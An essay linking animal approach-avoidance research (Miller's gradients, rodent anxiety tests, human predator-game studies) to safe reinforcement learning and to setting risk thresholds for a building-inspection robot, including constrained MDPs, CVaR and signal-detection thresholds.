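# Approach-avoidance conflict and risk thresholds for exploring agents

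## Conflict tests, safe exploration and risk thresholds

An approach-avoidance conflict arises when the same place, object or action could bring both reward and harm. A wheeled inspection robot mapping an unfamiliar building faces this conflict at many doorways. It has to drive through a doorway to map the room behind it, but some doorways open onto a drop, such as an empty lift shaft or a balcony without a railing. From the corridor, the robot's camera cannot always tell a shaft from a dark room. The robot will eventually fall if it enters every doorway, but it will map only the corridor if it enters none. Its operator therefore has to set a risk threshold, a number that specifies how much danger the robot may accept.

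Psychologists have put rats in much the same position since the 1940s, and have built theories of how an animal slows down, looks, and then goes ahead or leaves. Engineers have developed methods for safe exploration, which means learning by trying new actions while limiting the harm done during learning. Someone setting the robot's threshold could draw on both fields, but the terminology makes this harder, since "risk threshold" alone has at least four meanings.

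### Miller's gradients

In the 1930s the psychologist Kurt Lewin distinguished conflict over a single goal that both attracts and repels from a choice between two attractive goals or two repellent ones. Neal Miller, at Yale, turned Lewin's idea into an experiment. He trained hungry rats to run down a short alley for food and then gave them an electric shock at the food. According to the biographical entry *Miller, Neal Elgar*, the rats ran only part of the way on later trials, and they stopped farther from the food if the shock had been stronger.

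Miller's explanation, published in 1944, uses two tendencies. The pull towards the goal grows as the rat gets nearer, and so does the push away from it, but the push grows faster. Far from the food, approach is the stronger and the rat advances. Close to the food, avoidance is the stronger and the rat retreats. It therefore halts at about the distance where the two are equal. With straight lines the algebra is short. Let *x* be the distance from the goal, let approach have strength *a* − *bx* and avoidance *v* − *cx*, with *c* greater than *b*. The two are equal at

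$$x^{*} = \frac{v-a}{c-b}$$

A stronger shock raises *v* and moves the stopping point away from the food. More hunger raises *a* and moves it closer, and once *a* exceeds *v* the lines no longer cross and the rat reaches the food. Miller chose straight lines for convenience, but the argument holds as long as the avoidance curve is steeper than the approach curve at every distance.

A hungrier rat stops nearer the shock, where its avoidance is also stronger, so it takes more risk and is more frightened while taking it. If the inspection robot's controller weighed mapping reward against estimated danger in this way, an engineer who raised the reward for each new room would bring the robot closer to the edges without changing any safety settings.

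Judson Brown showed the difference in steepness by measuring how hard rats pulled against a harness. He trained one group to run to food and another to avoid a place where they had received shocks, then stopped each rat at a chosen point and recorded its pull in grams. The pull away from the shocks weakened more sharply with distance than the pull toward food. Miller's explanation was that hunger comes mostly from inside the animal and stays about the same all along the alley, while fear depends on the sights and smells of the dangerous place and fades as the rat leaves them behind. The steeper slope therefore depends on how hunger and fear work, and there is no reason to expect it in a robot. A robot whose depth sensor detects a missing floor only from one metre away would show no avoidance at two metres and strong avoidance at one.

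Researchers still use the model. *Cognitive models facilitate real-time inference of latent motives* applies the two gradients to players in a continuous control task, where movement often oscillates around the crossing point. In *Fear, anxiety and their disorders*, McNaughton cites the ethologist Robert Hinde's observation that a rat at the crossing point may also stop to groom its fur or clean its paws. Two opposed forces can explain the oscillation but do not obviously explain the grooming, which McNaughton takes as an early sign that conflict engages another system.

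### Four rodent tests

*Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* (Gencturk and Unal, 2024) covers four procedures that recur in later work. The elevated plus maze is a cross-shaped platform, typically 50 cm above the floor, with opaque walls around two opposite arms and the other two left open. The experimenter places a rat or mouse in the centre, records how often it enters the open arms and how long it stays there, and treats more time in them as a sign of less anxiety. The open field is an unfamiliar enclosed arena, usually square. The experimenter compares the time the animal spends along the walls with the time it spends in the middle over five minutes or more.

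Animals are cautious in the plus maze and the open field because they have an unlearned tendency to avoid bright, exposed places. Neither test involves punishment. An engineer would call this tendency a hazard prior, an agent's belief about the chance of harm before it experiences the situation.

The other two tests use real punishment. In the Vogel test, which *Effect of Estrous Cycle on Behavior of Females in Rodent Tests* dates to 1971, the experimenter deprives a rat of water, then gives it electric shocks for drinking and measures how much it keeps drinking. In the Geller-Seifter test, a rat presses a lever for food, with no penalty under one signal and mild foot shocks under another. In the version that *Imepitoin Shows Benzodiazepine-Like Effects in Models of Anxiety* describes, a white light marked the safe periods and a red light the punished ones. Food was available every 10 seconds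 on average under the red light, compared with every 15 under the white.

The white-light periods give a baseline for the same animal. A rat that presses less under both lights may be full or drowsy, while a rat that presses less only under red is holding back because of the shock. The Vogel test lacks this baseline. *To Approach or Avoid* notes that the conditioning takes place during the test itself, so a separate group of animals has to serve as the control, and differences in thirst or sensitivity to pain can be mistaken for differences in anxiety. Similarly, a robot that hangs back at dark doorways may be cautious or may just have a slow route planner, and its owner can tell which only by checking how it behaves at doorways known to be safe.

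### Fear and anxiety

In a theory published in 2000, Jeffrey Gray and Neil McNaughton distinguished fear from anxiety by function. McNaughton defines fear as the reactions that evolved to remove an animal from danger, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and anxiety as those that evolved to let it approach danger. McNaughton and Corr (2004), in *A two-dimensional neuropsychology of defense*, call this difference "defensive direction" and treat it as categorical and separate from the distance to the threat. For the robot, deciding whether to enter a dark doorway is an anxiety problem, while backing off an edge that its front wheels already overhang is a fear problem, which a downward-facing sensor wired to a reverse command may be enough to solve.

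Writers on the theory disagree about the role of uncertainty in it. *Hippocampal NMDA receptors and anxiety* describes fear as the response to a present threat and anxiety as the response to a potential one. *Differentiating anxiety from fear* counts new and ambiguous stimuli among the triggers of anxiety, alongside conflicts between goals. McNaughton objects to making uncertainty the defining feature, because Miller's rat has already met both the food and the shock and so is not uncertain about anything. The objection seems right. A robot told to photograph the inside of a lift shaft it has already mapped, for example, faces a conflict with almost no uncertainty, so more looking will not help it much, whereas at an unlit doorway looking may resolve the conflict entirely. The distinction between fear and anxiety is also less well supported in people than in rodents; *Towards a neuroscience-based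 theory of personality* calls the human evidence so far mixed.

Gray and McNaughton propose that the anxiety system, which they place largely in the hippocampus and connected regions, detects conflict between goals, inhibits the competing behaviours and prompts risk assessment. Behavioural inhibition means slowing or withholding approach when reward and possible threat coincide. Risk assessment is behaviour that gathers information about a possible threat before the animal approaches or leaves. A rat, for example, may stretch out low to the ground and survey what is ahead. *The reinforcement sensitivity theory affects questionnaire (RST-AQ)* adds that the animal searches memory as well as its surroundings, and that it then approaches or avoids depending on whether the reward or the threat is greater.

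Following the same sequence, the robot would register that a doorway scores high on both expected mapping and estimated danger, stop, and then tilt its depth sensor toward the floor beyond the sill and check the spot against any building plan. A risk limit alone allows the robot only to enter or refuse. Risk assessment adds the option of gathering information before anything irreversible happens.

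### Exploration with a limit on harm

Some researchers already describe animal caution in terms that engineers use. Bach (2016), in *The Cognitive Architecture of Anxiety-Like Behavioral Inhibition*, formalised behavioural inhibition in terms of reinforcement learning and tested the model on people playing a computer game in which they collected tokens while a virtual predator threatened them.

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and numerical reward. A state is the agent's situation, which for the robot is its position, speed and sensor readings. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving forward half a metre. A policy, written π, gives the probability of each action in each state. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, such as one point for every square metre newly mapped. The value of a state is the total reward the agent can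 expect from then on if it follows its policy. Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know, to find better policies.

Ordinary exploration assumes that mistakes are recoverable. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms assume that every state can be reached from every other state under some policy. This assumption fails when a robot falls down a lift shaft and cannot get out.

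The usual remedy is to record harm in a number of its own, the cost, instead of subtracting it from the reward. If a fall merely took points away, enough newly mapped rooms could pay for it. The resulting problem is a constrained Markov decision process, in which the agent maximises reward while expected cost stays within a budget *d*:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

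Here *s* is the state, *a* the action, *r* the reward and *c* the cost at step *t*. The symbol 𝔼 means the average over everything that might happen under the policy, and *H* is the number of steps in one episode, such as one mapping run. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this form, with κ for the budget. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) uses β for the budget and also discounts costs, multiplying them by a factor γ for each step of delay. With γ at 0.99, a fall at step 300 counts for about a twentieth as much as a fall at the start, though the repair bill is the same. A budget set for discounted costs therefore can't be reused when costs are not discounted.

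The formula also doesn't match the behavior of Miller's rat, which will go all the way to the shock if it is hungry enough. In the constrained problem, doubling the reward for every room doesn't change which policies are permitted, because reward does not appear in the constraint.

The formula does not, however, limit harm during training. A robot could fall two hundred times in training and still end with a policy that meets the budget. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) therefore tracks a cost rate, the total cost in training divided by the number of steps. Some of the formulations that Wachi and colleagues survey require the agent to respect a limit at every step, even while it is learning, for uses such as planetary exploration and medical treatment.

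### Four meanings of "risk threshold"

Suppose a robot's cost function assigns 1 to a scraped door frame and 100 to a fall. Under policy A, the robot scrapes one frame in every run. Under policy B, it falls in one run out of 100 and does no damage in the others. Both policies have an expected cost of 1 per run, so a cost budget of *d* = 1 admits both. The term "risk threshold" sometimes refers to a budget on expected cost, which does not distinguish steady small damage from a rare disaster.

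A limit on the probability of violation can distinguish policy A from policy B. If the chance of a fall in any run must stay below half a percent, policy A passes and policy B fails. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a version with two numbers, a level of total cost and the largest acceptable probability of exceeding it. Either might appear in a specification as "the threshold". Limits of this kind are hard to optimise directly. Wachi and colleagues describe a common substitute, a limit on the expected number of visits to unsafe states. The probability of at least one visit can never be larger than that number, so the substitute is conservative.

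Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome within a chosen worst fraction of cases. An engineer can constrain it instead of expected cost. Over the worst 10% of runs, policy A averages a cost of 1 and policy B averages 10; over the worst 1%, policy B averages 100. The chosen fraction is often called the risk threshold or risk level, but it only determines which runs to average over. The engineer still has to set a limit on that average. Some authors use α for the worst fraction and others use it for a confidence level, so α = 0.1 and α = 0.9 can refer to the same tail.

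The last meaning is a trigger level on a danger signal. At each doorway, the robot estimates the chance that going through will end in a fall. If that chance is above a set level, the robot stops and looks, or hands control to a fallback policy, a behaviour already known to be safe. The most similar constraints in the survey by Wachi and colleagues apply at every time step, with a limit that may change over time. Those constraints limit the cost itself, whereas a trigger acts on an estimate of the cost, which may be wrong. Even when the estimates are correct, a trigger does not limit the total risk as a budget would. If the trigger is 2% and the robot passes through 40 doorways that each carry an independent 1% chance of a fall, it never reaches the trigger, but its chance of falling somewhere along the way is about 33%.

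Miller's stopping point looks most like a trigger, because it is where one signal overtakes another and the behaviour changes. The alley and plus-maze experiments set no budget for the rat, and a count of open-arm entries or punished lever presses is neither a probability nor a cost. Anyone applying the animal work to the robot therefore has to specify which of the four numbers they mean. Can the way animals regulate caution help an engineer set any of these numbers, or change it as the robot gains experience?

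## What conflict experiments show about caution in animals and people

An engineer who wanted to borrow a threshold from animals would need to know how caution changes as the danger or the potential loss grows. Rodent tests seldom show this because experimenters usually keep the threat at one level. Bach, Guitart-Masip and colleagues (2014) varied both the danger and the potential loss in a computer game for people (*Human Hippocampus Arbitrates Approach-Avoidance Conflict*).

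The player moves a triangle around a grid of 24 by 16 squares, collecting tokens worth money, while a predator sleeps in one corner. The predator can wake at any time and chase the player, but it cannot enter a safe square in the opposite corner. If it catches the player, the round ends and the player loses every token from that round. A coloured frame shows which of three predators is present. The three predators catch the player with probabilities of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, which players must learn from experience.

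Three groups of healthy volunteers (24, 25 and 19 people) played the game. The more dangerous predators ran faster in the first group's version and were more likely to wake in the other two. In all three groups, people stayed farther from the more dangerous predators, spent more time in the safe square and collected fewer tokens per second. These differences grew as a round went on and the player had more tokens to lose. Similarly, a robot that stores its map on board has more to lose as it explores, since a fall at the fortieth doorway destroys more work than a fall at the first. If it transmits each room as it goes, the amount at risk stays about the same throughout the run, so it doesn't have this reason to tighten its threshold.

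Late in a round, though, players barely distinguished the medium predator from the most dangerous one on many measures. Bach and colleagues take this as a sign that players were not simply maximising their winnings. It could also be partly a ceiling effect, since someone who already hides from the medium predator for most of a round cannot hide much more from the most dangerous one. In the published table of statistics, the figures for the second and third groups are identical throughout, which looks like a copying error because the groups consisted of different people. The general pattern does not depend on that table, because healthy players in a later trial behaved in much the same way.

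### Less caution, similar earnings

The third group played in a brain scanner. Activity in the front part of the left hippocampus, which corresponds to the ventral hippocampus in rodents, rose with the threat level but did not vary with how far players kept from the predator or how long they hid. A scan cannot show whether the hippocampus causes caution, so the researchers also tested seven epilepsy patients with hippocampal damage and 12 healthy people of similar age.

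The patients spent less time in the safe square than the controls, and the gap in caution widened as a round went on. When the predator woke, it caught the patients in 95.6% of chases and the controls in 71.9%. The patients were not noticeably faster or more restless, and overall they rated the predators' danger much as the controls did. All seven took epilepsy drugs, which might reduce anxiety, although Bach and colleagues think the drugs are unlikely to explain the results.

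The patients collected many more tokens before the predator woke, which made up for some of their losses. They earned an average of 2.1, compared with 3.1 for the controls, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.08). A 95% confidence interval calculated from these figures runs from about 2.2 less to 0.2 more for the patients, so they may well have earned less, but the sample was too small to be sure.

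Still, there is a simple reason why a large difference in captures can go with a small difference in earnings. Suppose a player collects *g* tokens per second outside the safe square and faces a constant chance *h* per second of losing them all. A player who goes back after *T* seconds keeps, on average,

$$E(T) = g\,T\,e^{-hT}$$

tokens, where the last factor is the chance of getting back in time. The average is highest at *T* = 1/*h*, but it is fairly flat around that peak.

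| Time outside, as a multiple of the best time | Chance of capture | Tokens kept, relative to the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 39% | 82% |
| 0.7 | 50% | 94% |
| 1.0 | 63% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 78% | 91% |

A player who stays out for 1.5 times the best time keeps nearly as many tokens as one who stays out for 0.7 times the best time, but the predator catches the first player in 78% of rounds and the second in 50%. This difference hardly matters in the game, where losing tokens is the only harm. For a robot, the equivalent of a capture would be a fall. If the reward for mapping also changes little around the best time, an engineer could prevent a good share of the falls by giving up a few percent of the mapping. The operator also couldn't tell from the reward how often the robot was falling, so it would be useful to record falls separately.

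Korn, Vunder and colleagues (2017), in *Amygdala Lesions Reduce Anxiety-like Behavior…*, used the same game to test lorazepam, a benzodiazepine that relieves anxiety. In a preregistered, double-blind trial, 29 people took 1 mg and 30 took a placebo. People on placebo spent more and more time near the safe square as a round went on, and this increase was smaller in people on lorazepam. The groups did not differ in reaction time or in the speed of their eye movements, which is a sensitive sign of drowsiness.

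Both groups also gave similar estimates of how likely each predator was to wake. The drug therefore seems to have changed what people did about the danger but not their beliefs about it, although a rating is a crude measure of what someone believes during a game. The equivalent for the robot would be raising the trigger level at a doorway without changing how it estimates the chance of a fall.

The two groups kept similar numbers of tokens. Korn and colleagues conclude that both maximised their collection, by different strategies, but the data do not establish this. With a flat peak, one would expect similar totals even if one or both groups had missed the best strategy.

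The same paper covers identical twins, aged 40, in whom a rare genetic disease had destroyed most of the amygdala on both sides. The amygdala lies beside the hippocampus and is rich in the receptors that benzodiazepines act on. Compared with 17 healthy women, the twins retreated less as their tokens accumulated, much like the hippocampal patients in 2014. They too kept about as many tokens as the controls.

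This conflicts with work on rodents, in which amygdala damage did not affect unlearned caution and made animals more cautious when there was an obvious reward. The human result is also uncertain. The twins share their genes, their disease had developed gradually since childhood, and they played in Bonn while the controls played in Zurich. On a score combining all seven measures of caution, the difference between the twins and the controls narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054, one-sided).

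### Going out and coming back

In the token-collecting game, it is hard to tell whether a player who spends too long outside the safe square sets out too readily or returns too slowly. Bach, Hoffmann and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Hippocampal and Amygdala Contribution to Human Anxiety-Like Behavior*, used a simpler game to distinguish these two problems. The player waits in a safe square until a token appears next to it, then decides whether to dash out, take the token and come back. For each 100 milliseconds outside, the chance of capture is 10%, 20% or 30%, depending on the predator. Each round offers up to six tokens, one at a time, and a player who is caught loses all those collected so far.

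The researchers tested five patients. In three, surgeons had removed parts of both the hippocampus and the amygdala on one side. One man had damage only to the hippocampus, on both sides. One woman, a twin from the 2017 study, had damage almost entirely limited to the amygdala.

Healthy people went out less often when they had more tokens to lose. The man with hippocampal damage kept going out even when he had several to lose, and his willingness to go out fell less steeply with the possible loss than that of any of his nine controls. He returned at an ordinary speed, faster than 56% of them. The woman with amygdala damage made ordinary decisions about going out but returned more slowly than 90% of her controls. The three surgical patients, who had lost parts of both the hippocampus and the amygdala, went out more than controls when the possible loss was high and also returned slowly.

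This could explain why the twin resembled the hippocampal patients in the earlier game, since both problems leave a player outside for longer. But the contrast between the hippocampus and the amygdala rests largely on one person with each kind of damage, and being slower than 90% of controls is not very unusual, since one healthy person in ten is that slow.

The distinction is useful to the robot's operator even if the anatomy behind it turns out to be wrong. A robot that keeps ending up with its wheels over an edge may be entering too many doorways, or it may be braking too late once it detects the drop. Making it enter less readily would reduce the number of edges it meets but wouldn't make it brake sooner. To tell which problem the robot has, the operator has to log the decision to enter separately from the time the robot takes to back away.

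The healthy players in the 2019 study overestimated their chance of capture by about 36 percentage points, but they judged the difference in risk between more and less dangerous situations almost exactly right. An engineer could set a workable trigger on a signal like that by trial and error, but would make serious errors by treating it as a probability.

### Hesitation and its consequences

Some of this caution could come from a Pavlovian bias, a learned tendency to withdraw from whatever predicts harm, whether or not withdrawing helps. If hesitation came only from this bias, people would keep hesitating even when hesitating put them in danger.

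Bach tested this with 38 people in a version of the dash-and-return game. One group started each round in the safe square, where waiting carried no risk. The other started outside it, where the predator could catch them while they hesitated. The second group set off about 150 milliseconds sooner. They also sped up with practice, from an average of 404 milliseconds in the first 45 rounds to 358 in the next 45, while the group that started in safety went only from 515 to 507. Hesitation therefore depends, at least partly, on its consequences. The robot's designer needs to build in the same flexibility, because stopping to look is a poor response when the robot is in the path of a closing fire door.

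The people who started in safety had nothing to gain by hesitating either, because the predator was equally likely to wake at any moment. Bach suggests that they assumed a link between reward and danger, as if the appearance of a token alerted the predator. Such links exist in nature and make a short delay sensible. In a second experiment, 20 people tried to catch the predator awake by pressing a key, with no risk to themselves. They mostly pressed just after a token appeared, although they knew the tokens were irrelevant to this task. The share of presses unrelated to tokens rose only from 35% to 41% over two blocks.

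This behaves like a strong hazard prior, and players have little chance to correct it in the ordinary game. To learn that an immediate dash is no more dangerous than a delayed one, they would have to try the immediate dashes they believe are dangerous. A robot that has learned to wait at every dark doorway would have the same difficulty.

### What rodent circuits add

Researchers can switch off much smaller parts of a rat's brain than disease or surgery removes from a person's. Bryant and Barker (2020), in *Arbitration of Approach-Avoidance Conflict by Ventral Hippocampus*, review how such experiments have affected Gray's theory. Rats whose entire ventral hippocampus is destroyed venture more into the open arms of the plus maze and keep their spatial memory, which fits the theory well.

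Interventions on smaller parts of the ventral hippocampus have mixed effects. Inactivating CA3 increases approach under conflict, while inactivating the neighbouring CA1 increases avoidance. Stimulating the CA1 cells that project to the lateral hypothalamus also increases avoidance, so CA1 does not simply promote approach.

Yeates, Leavitt and colleagues (2022), in *Parallel ventral hippocampus-lateral septum pathways differentially regulate approach-avoidance conflict*, studied the pathways from CA3 and CA1 to their separate targets in the lateral septum, a region that inhibits parts of the hypothalamus. They taught rats that one pattern of bars along the arm of a maze signaled sugar, another signaled a foot shock and a third signaled nothing. They then silenced one of the two pathways with a drug and let the rats choose between a neutral arm and an arm that combined the sugar and shock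 patterns.

Rats with the CA3 pathway silenced spent much longer in the conflict arm and backed out of it less. Rats with the CA1 pathway silenced spent longer in both arms, as if they were less inhibited in general. When hungry rats found a food pellet in an unfamiliar arena, silencing the CA3 pathway made them bite it sooner, while silencing the CA1 pathway made them slower to bite, perhaps because they were busy exploring. In a familiar cage, neither group differed from its controls.

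Neither manipulation had much effect on the rats' preferences when the sugar or shock pattern appeared alone. The rats still sought sugar and avoided shock, so they had not forgotten what the patterns meant. Neither manipulation changed behaviour in the plus maze. A rat can become bolder in one standard test of caution and stay the same in another, so a single score may not capture an agent's caution.

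The effect also depends on the type of cue that creates the conflict. Dhawan, Pinter and colleagues (2023), in *Male rodent perirhinal cortex, but not ventral hippocampus, inhibition induces approach bias*, used small objects instead of patterns that fill an arm of a maze. Rats walked down a runway past a pair of objects to a box where they had previously received sugar or a shock, depending on the pair. In the conflict test, the researchers combined a sugar object with a shock object. They used light to switch off either ventral CA3 or the perirhinal cortex, a neighbouring region that helps animals recognise objects.

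Rats with the perirhinal cortex switched off stayed longer in the box and retreated from it less, but they did not enter it more often. The effect was the same when the light came on only after the rats had examined the objects, so a failure to recognise the objects is unlikely to explain it. Switching off the perirhinal cortex made no clear difference when the conflict came from patterns in a maze.

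Switching off CA3 had no effect on the object test, but it made the same rats spend more time in the open arms of the plus maze, so it is hard to dismiss the negative result as a technical failure. However, the group was small, with nine treated rats and six controls, and the rest of the ventral hippocampus remained active. Despite the paper's title, the finding is better evidence that this task does not require CA3 than that it does not require the ventral hippocampus as a whole.

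### One arbiter or several controllers

Brain damage does not change all of these decisions in a similar way, which suggests that no single anxiety system settles every conflict. Studies of rats, which provide stronger evidence here than studies of patients, show that the part of the brain that matters depends on whether the threat comes from an object or a place. The 2019 study suggests that deciding to go out and hurrying back may also be controlled separately.

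Brain scans of people suggest further divisions. Loh, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Parsing the Role of the Hippocampus in Approach–Avoidance Conflict*, designed a gambling task that separates avoidance from risk assessment. A player sees 2 to 12 tokens, worth 10 pence each, and one of them may hide a bomb that costs 120 pence. The player can accept the gamble, reject it, or pay 20 pence to look under half of the tokens first. With 12 tokens and a 50% chance of a bomb, accepting is worth 60 − 60 = 0 pence on average, the same as rejecting. Looking first is worth an average of 10 pence after the fee, because a player who finds the bomb can reject the gamble, and one who doesn't faces a lower risk.

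In the 20 people scanned, a lower part of the front of the hippocampus was selectively active when they rejected a gamble, and the strength of this activity varied with their anxiety scores. An upper part carried signals about the value of the options, which were stronger when the gamble could bring a loss. These scans cannot show that either part is necessary, but the two parts appear to do different things.

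Bryant and Barker describe three possibilities for the ventral hippocampus. It might compare reward with threat and choose a response, it might only pass on information about the situation, or it might contribute to the choice without being able to make it alone. They favour the view that it makes the choice, promoting or suppressing action through different outputs depending on context. The object experiment, published later, is hard to reconcile with any version of this view in which the ventral hippocampus decides every conflict.

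The evidence still supports a weaker form of Gray's idea. In the rat experiments, silencing the CA3 pathway or the perirhinal cortex increased approach when reward and threat coincided, but mostly left the response to either one alone intact. This is good evidence for inhibition that depends on conflict. That inhibition has several sources, but the rat must settle on one action, and the sources may converge downstream. Both pathways that Yeates and colleagues studied end in the septum, though in different parts of it, and Dhawan and colleagues name the septum as one of two places where the perirhinal cortex might act to suppress approach.

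Robots need not imitate the hippocampus, but many have several controllers, such as a planner that scores doorways on the map, a camera system that recognises hazards and a sensor that stops the wheels at an edge. Each has its own threshold, and together they can be far more cautious than any one alone. If three independent controllers each refuse 5% of safe doorways, and any one can veto entry, the robot will refuse about 14% of safe doorways. An operator who adjusts only one controller may see little change in behaviour and wrongly conclude that the estimate of danger is at fault.

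### How much the tests can support

Much of the human evidence comes from one group of researchers and a few patients. The main hippocampal study included seven patients and the first amygdala study included two. In many of them the damage had developed gradually, which gives other parts of the brain time to compensate. Researchers can repeat the drug experiments and the studies of healthy volunteers with larger samples, but they can't easily find more people with such selective brain damage.

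Losing tokens is also unlike getting hurt. Researchers are not allowed to expose people to predators or strong shocks, and people may handle an abstract, deliberate choice differently from an immediate threat. *Cross-species anxiety tests in psychiatry* (Bach, 2021) proposes checking whether human and animal tests are comparable by seeing if the same drugs and the same brain damage change behaviour in both species. The token-collecting game meets this criterion for lorazepam. So does a human version of the plus maze, in which people walk on a real platform while virtual reality shows them a deep drop. They prefer the closed arms, and lorazepam weakens this preference while yohimbine, a drug that provokes anxiety, strengthens it. The virtual drop is closer to the robot's problem than the loss of a token.

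Caution in the human computer games is only weakly linked to the anxiety people report. In a study of 781 adolescents that Bach reviews, caution in the token-collecting game was fairly stable over two years, so it does measure something about a person. It was related to sex, IQ, impulsivity and how daring the adolescents said they were, but not to how anxious they said they were. None of the three games in the review has a replicated relation with self-reported anxiety.

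The tests have a worse record in medicine. Rodent tests have steadily produced promising drugs, but according to Bach this has led to no clinical innovation for decades. For example, drugs that block corticotropin-releasing factor, a hormone involved in stress, reduced the startle response of rats in a threatening place. They had no effect in the corresponding test on people and failed as treatments, so the two species seem to differ in this case. A deeper problem is that people with an anxiety disorder persistently avoid harmless things, while the tests measure brief and reasonable avoidance of things that can cause harm. Bach accepts that different mechanisms may control the two kinds of avoidance.

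An engineer could fairly reply that a robot needs a model of reasonable avoidance, not an anxiety disorder. This answers the objection about failed drugs, at least where they failed because the tests are poor models of illness. It also answers the objection about questionnaires, since the engineer wants to predict behaviour rather than feelings. Species differences matter less as well, because a principle taken from rats can be useful to a robot even if people work differently.

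Healthy players' caution changed in a sensible direction as the danger and the stakes rose, which is a reason to consider a threshold that changes in the same way. But the tests do not show that their level of caution was right, even for the game. The players hesitated when hesitating gained them nothing, barely distinguished a medium threat from a high one, and kept no more tokens than people on lorazepam.

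The harm in the experiments is also frequent and survivable. Players in the token-collecting game settled into a stable strategy after about 20 to 40 rounds with each predator, and the least dangerous predator had a catch probability of 0.2. If that probability were half a percent per round, the predator would catch only about 18% of players within 40 rounds, and the rest would have no capture to learn from. The robot's operator faces a situation closer to this one, and the first fall may also destroy the robot.

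## Choosing what to limit and setting the first threshold

The robot cannot learn its first threshold from its own falls, so someone has to work it out beforehand. That person has to decide whether harm should be penalised or capped, how large the penalty or limit should be, and whether it applies to the average outcome or to the worst ones. Behavioural ecologists have studied similar decisions in how animals divide their time between feeding and staying safe, and have measured how those decisions change with hunger and danger.

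### A price or a limit

If the operator subtracts a penalty for each fall from the mapping reward, the robot will trade the risk of falling against the reward. Suppose the penalty is 500 points. The robot will accept a 2% chance of falling to map a room worth a little more than 10 points, and a 50% chance to map a hall worth 600. Raising the penalty to 5,000 increases the reward needed to justify each risk, but for any finite penalty and any chance of falling below 100%, some reward is large enough. The trade-off can also change by accident. If an engineer switches the reward from square metres to square feet without changing the penalty, the penalty becomes nearly eleven times smaller relative to the reward.

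Animals will take risks to get more food. *Indirect risk effects reduce feeding efficiency of ducks during spring* cites theoretical work by McNamara and Houston in which an animal should accept more risk when food is richer. It also describes minnows that refused to feed where they had recently met a simulated predator unless food was much denser there than elsewhere.

A price suits an animal because hunger and predators threaten the same thing. *The influence of the starvation–predation trade‐off* gives an animal's total death rate as

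$$\mu = \phi\,S(\tau) + \rho\,\alpha\,\beta$$

The first term is the death rate from starvation, where φ is how often bad weather or a similar interruption stops the animal from foraging, and *S*(τ) is the chance that the interruption outlasts its reserves. The second is the death rate from predation, where ρ is the share of time the animal spends foraging, α is the rate of attacks during that time, and β is the chance that an attack kills. More foraging builds reserves and so reduces starvation, but it increases predation. Both terms are in deaths per unit of time, so they can be added without deciding how much weight to give each.

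Mapped floor and broken hardware have no common unit. Money can serve as one if the same company pays for the robot and benefits from the map, so setting a price on damage is reasonable in that case. A price is also reasonable for small, frequent, repairable harm such as scraped paint, because repair bills will soon show whether the price is wrong. A limit is better for irreversible harm, for harm to people who gain nothing from the map, and for harm whose price is a guess. However, a limit may make the robot give up a very valuable room because the risk is slightly too high, and if no useful route meets the limit, the robot will stay in the corridor.

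Ecologists have also combined the two quantities as a ratio. *The Many Faces of Fear* describes Gilliam and Fraser's rule that prey should forage where mortality is lowest relative to the rate of feeding. A robot following this rule would accept twice the danger per minute in a hall it could map three times as fast. That is sensible when the robot has to map a fixed area with as few falls as possible. But the rule only ranks places, so the robot would still choose one even if every option were terrible.

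### From the costs of errors to a number

At each doorway the robot can make two errors: it can enter a dangerous doorway or refuse a safe one. Signal detection theory, which deals with decisions from noisy evidence, derives the threshold from the cost of each error. Let a safe room be worth *b*, let a fall cost *L*, and let *p* be the chance of a fall. Refusing is worth nothing, and entering is worth (1 − *p*)*b* − *pL* on average. The robot should therefore enter only when

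$$p < \frac{b}{b+L}$$

If a safe doorway is worth 1 and a fall costs 500, the threshold is 1/501, or about 0.2%.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses similar reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as anxiety, pain and coughing, so often respond when there is no threat. If an animal loses 100 calories by fleeing and would lose 10,000 in a lion attack, and fleeing gives complete protection, it should flee from any noise with more than a 1% chance of being a lion. This threshold is the loss from fleeing divided by the loss from an attack, because fleeing uses up the 100 calories whether or not there is a lion. A robot that refuses to enter a real lift shaft loses nothing by refusing, which is why its formula divides by 501 where Nesse's would divide by 500. That difference is trivial, but if the two losses were equal, the robot's formula would give a threshold of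 50% and Nesse's would give 100%.

Nesse concludes that 99% of the animal's responses will be false alarms and that this is normal. This figure applies only to noises right at the threshold. The animal also flees from noises that are much more likely to be lions, so the overall share of false alarms should be lower. Still, at a threshold of 0.2%, the robot may rightly refuse about 500 safe borderline doorways for every shaft it avoids, so a long record of needless refusals does not show its owner that the threshold is too strict.

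Better information reduces these refusals. Suppose one doorway in 50 opens onto a drop, and the sensor readings from safe and dangerous doorways form two bell curves of equal width. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, a robot using the 1/501 threshold will refuse 56% of safe doorways and enter 1.5% of dangerous ones. With a better sensor that puts the centres four standard deviations apart, those figures fall to 8% and 0.5%. Changing only the threshold would lower one figure but raise the other.

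### One doorway and a whole mission

Like any trigger, the 1/501 threshold does not limit the total risk of a mission. If the robot enters 200 doorways that each carry an independent 1/501 chance of a fall, its chance of falling at least once is

$$1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{501}\right)^{200}\approx 33\%$$

This is the worst case, since most doorways that pass will be safer than the threshold requires. With the weaker sensor in the example above, the doorways the robot enters have an average risk of about 0.07%, so entering 200 of them gives a 13% chance of a fall.

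An operator who accepts at most a 5% chance of a fall per mission needs a limit of about 0.026% per doorway if the risks are independent. Dividing 5% by the 200 doorways gives 0.025%, which is slightly stricter and works even if the risks are not independent, for example because one faulty sensor misjudges many doorways.

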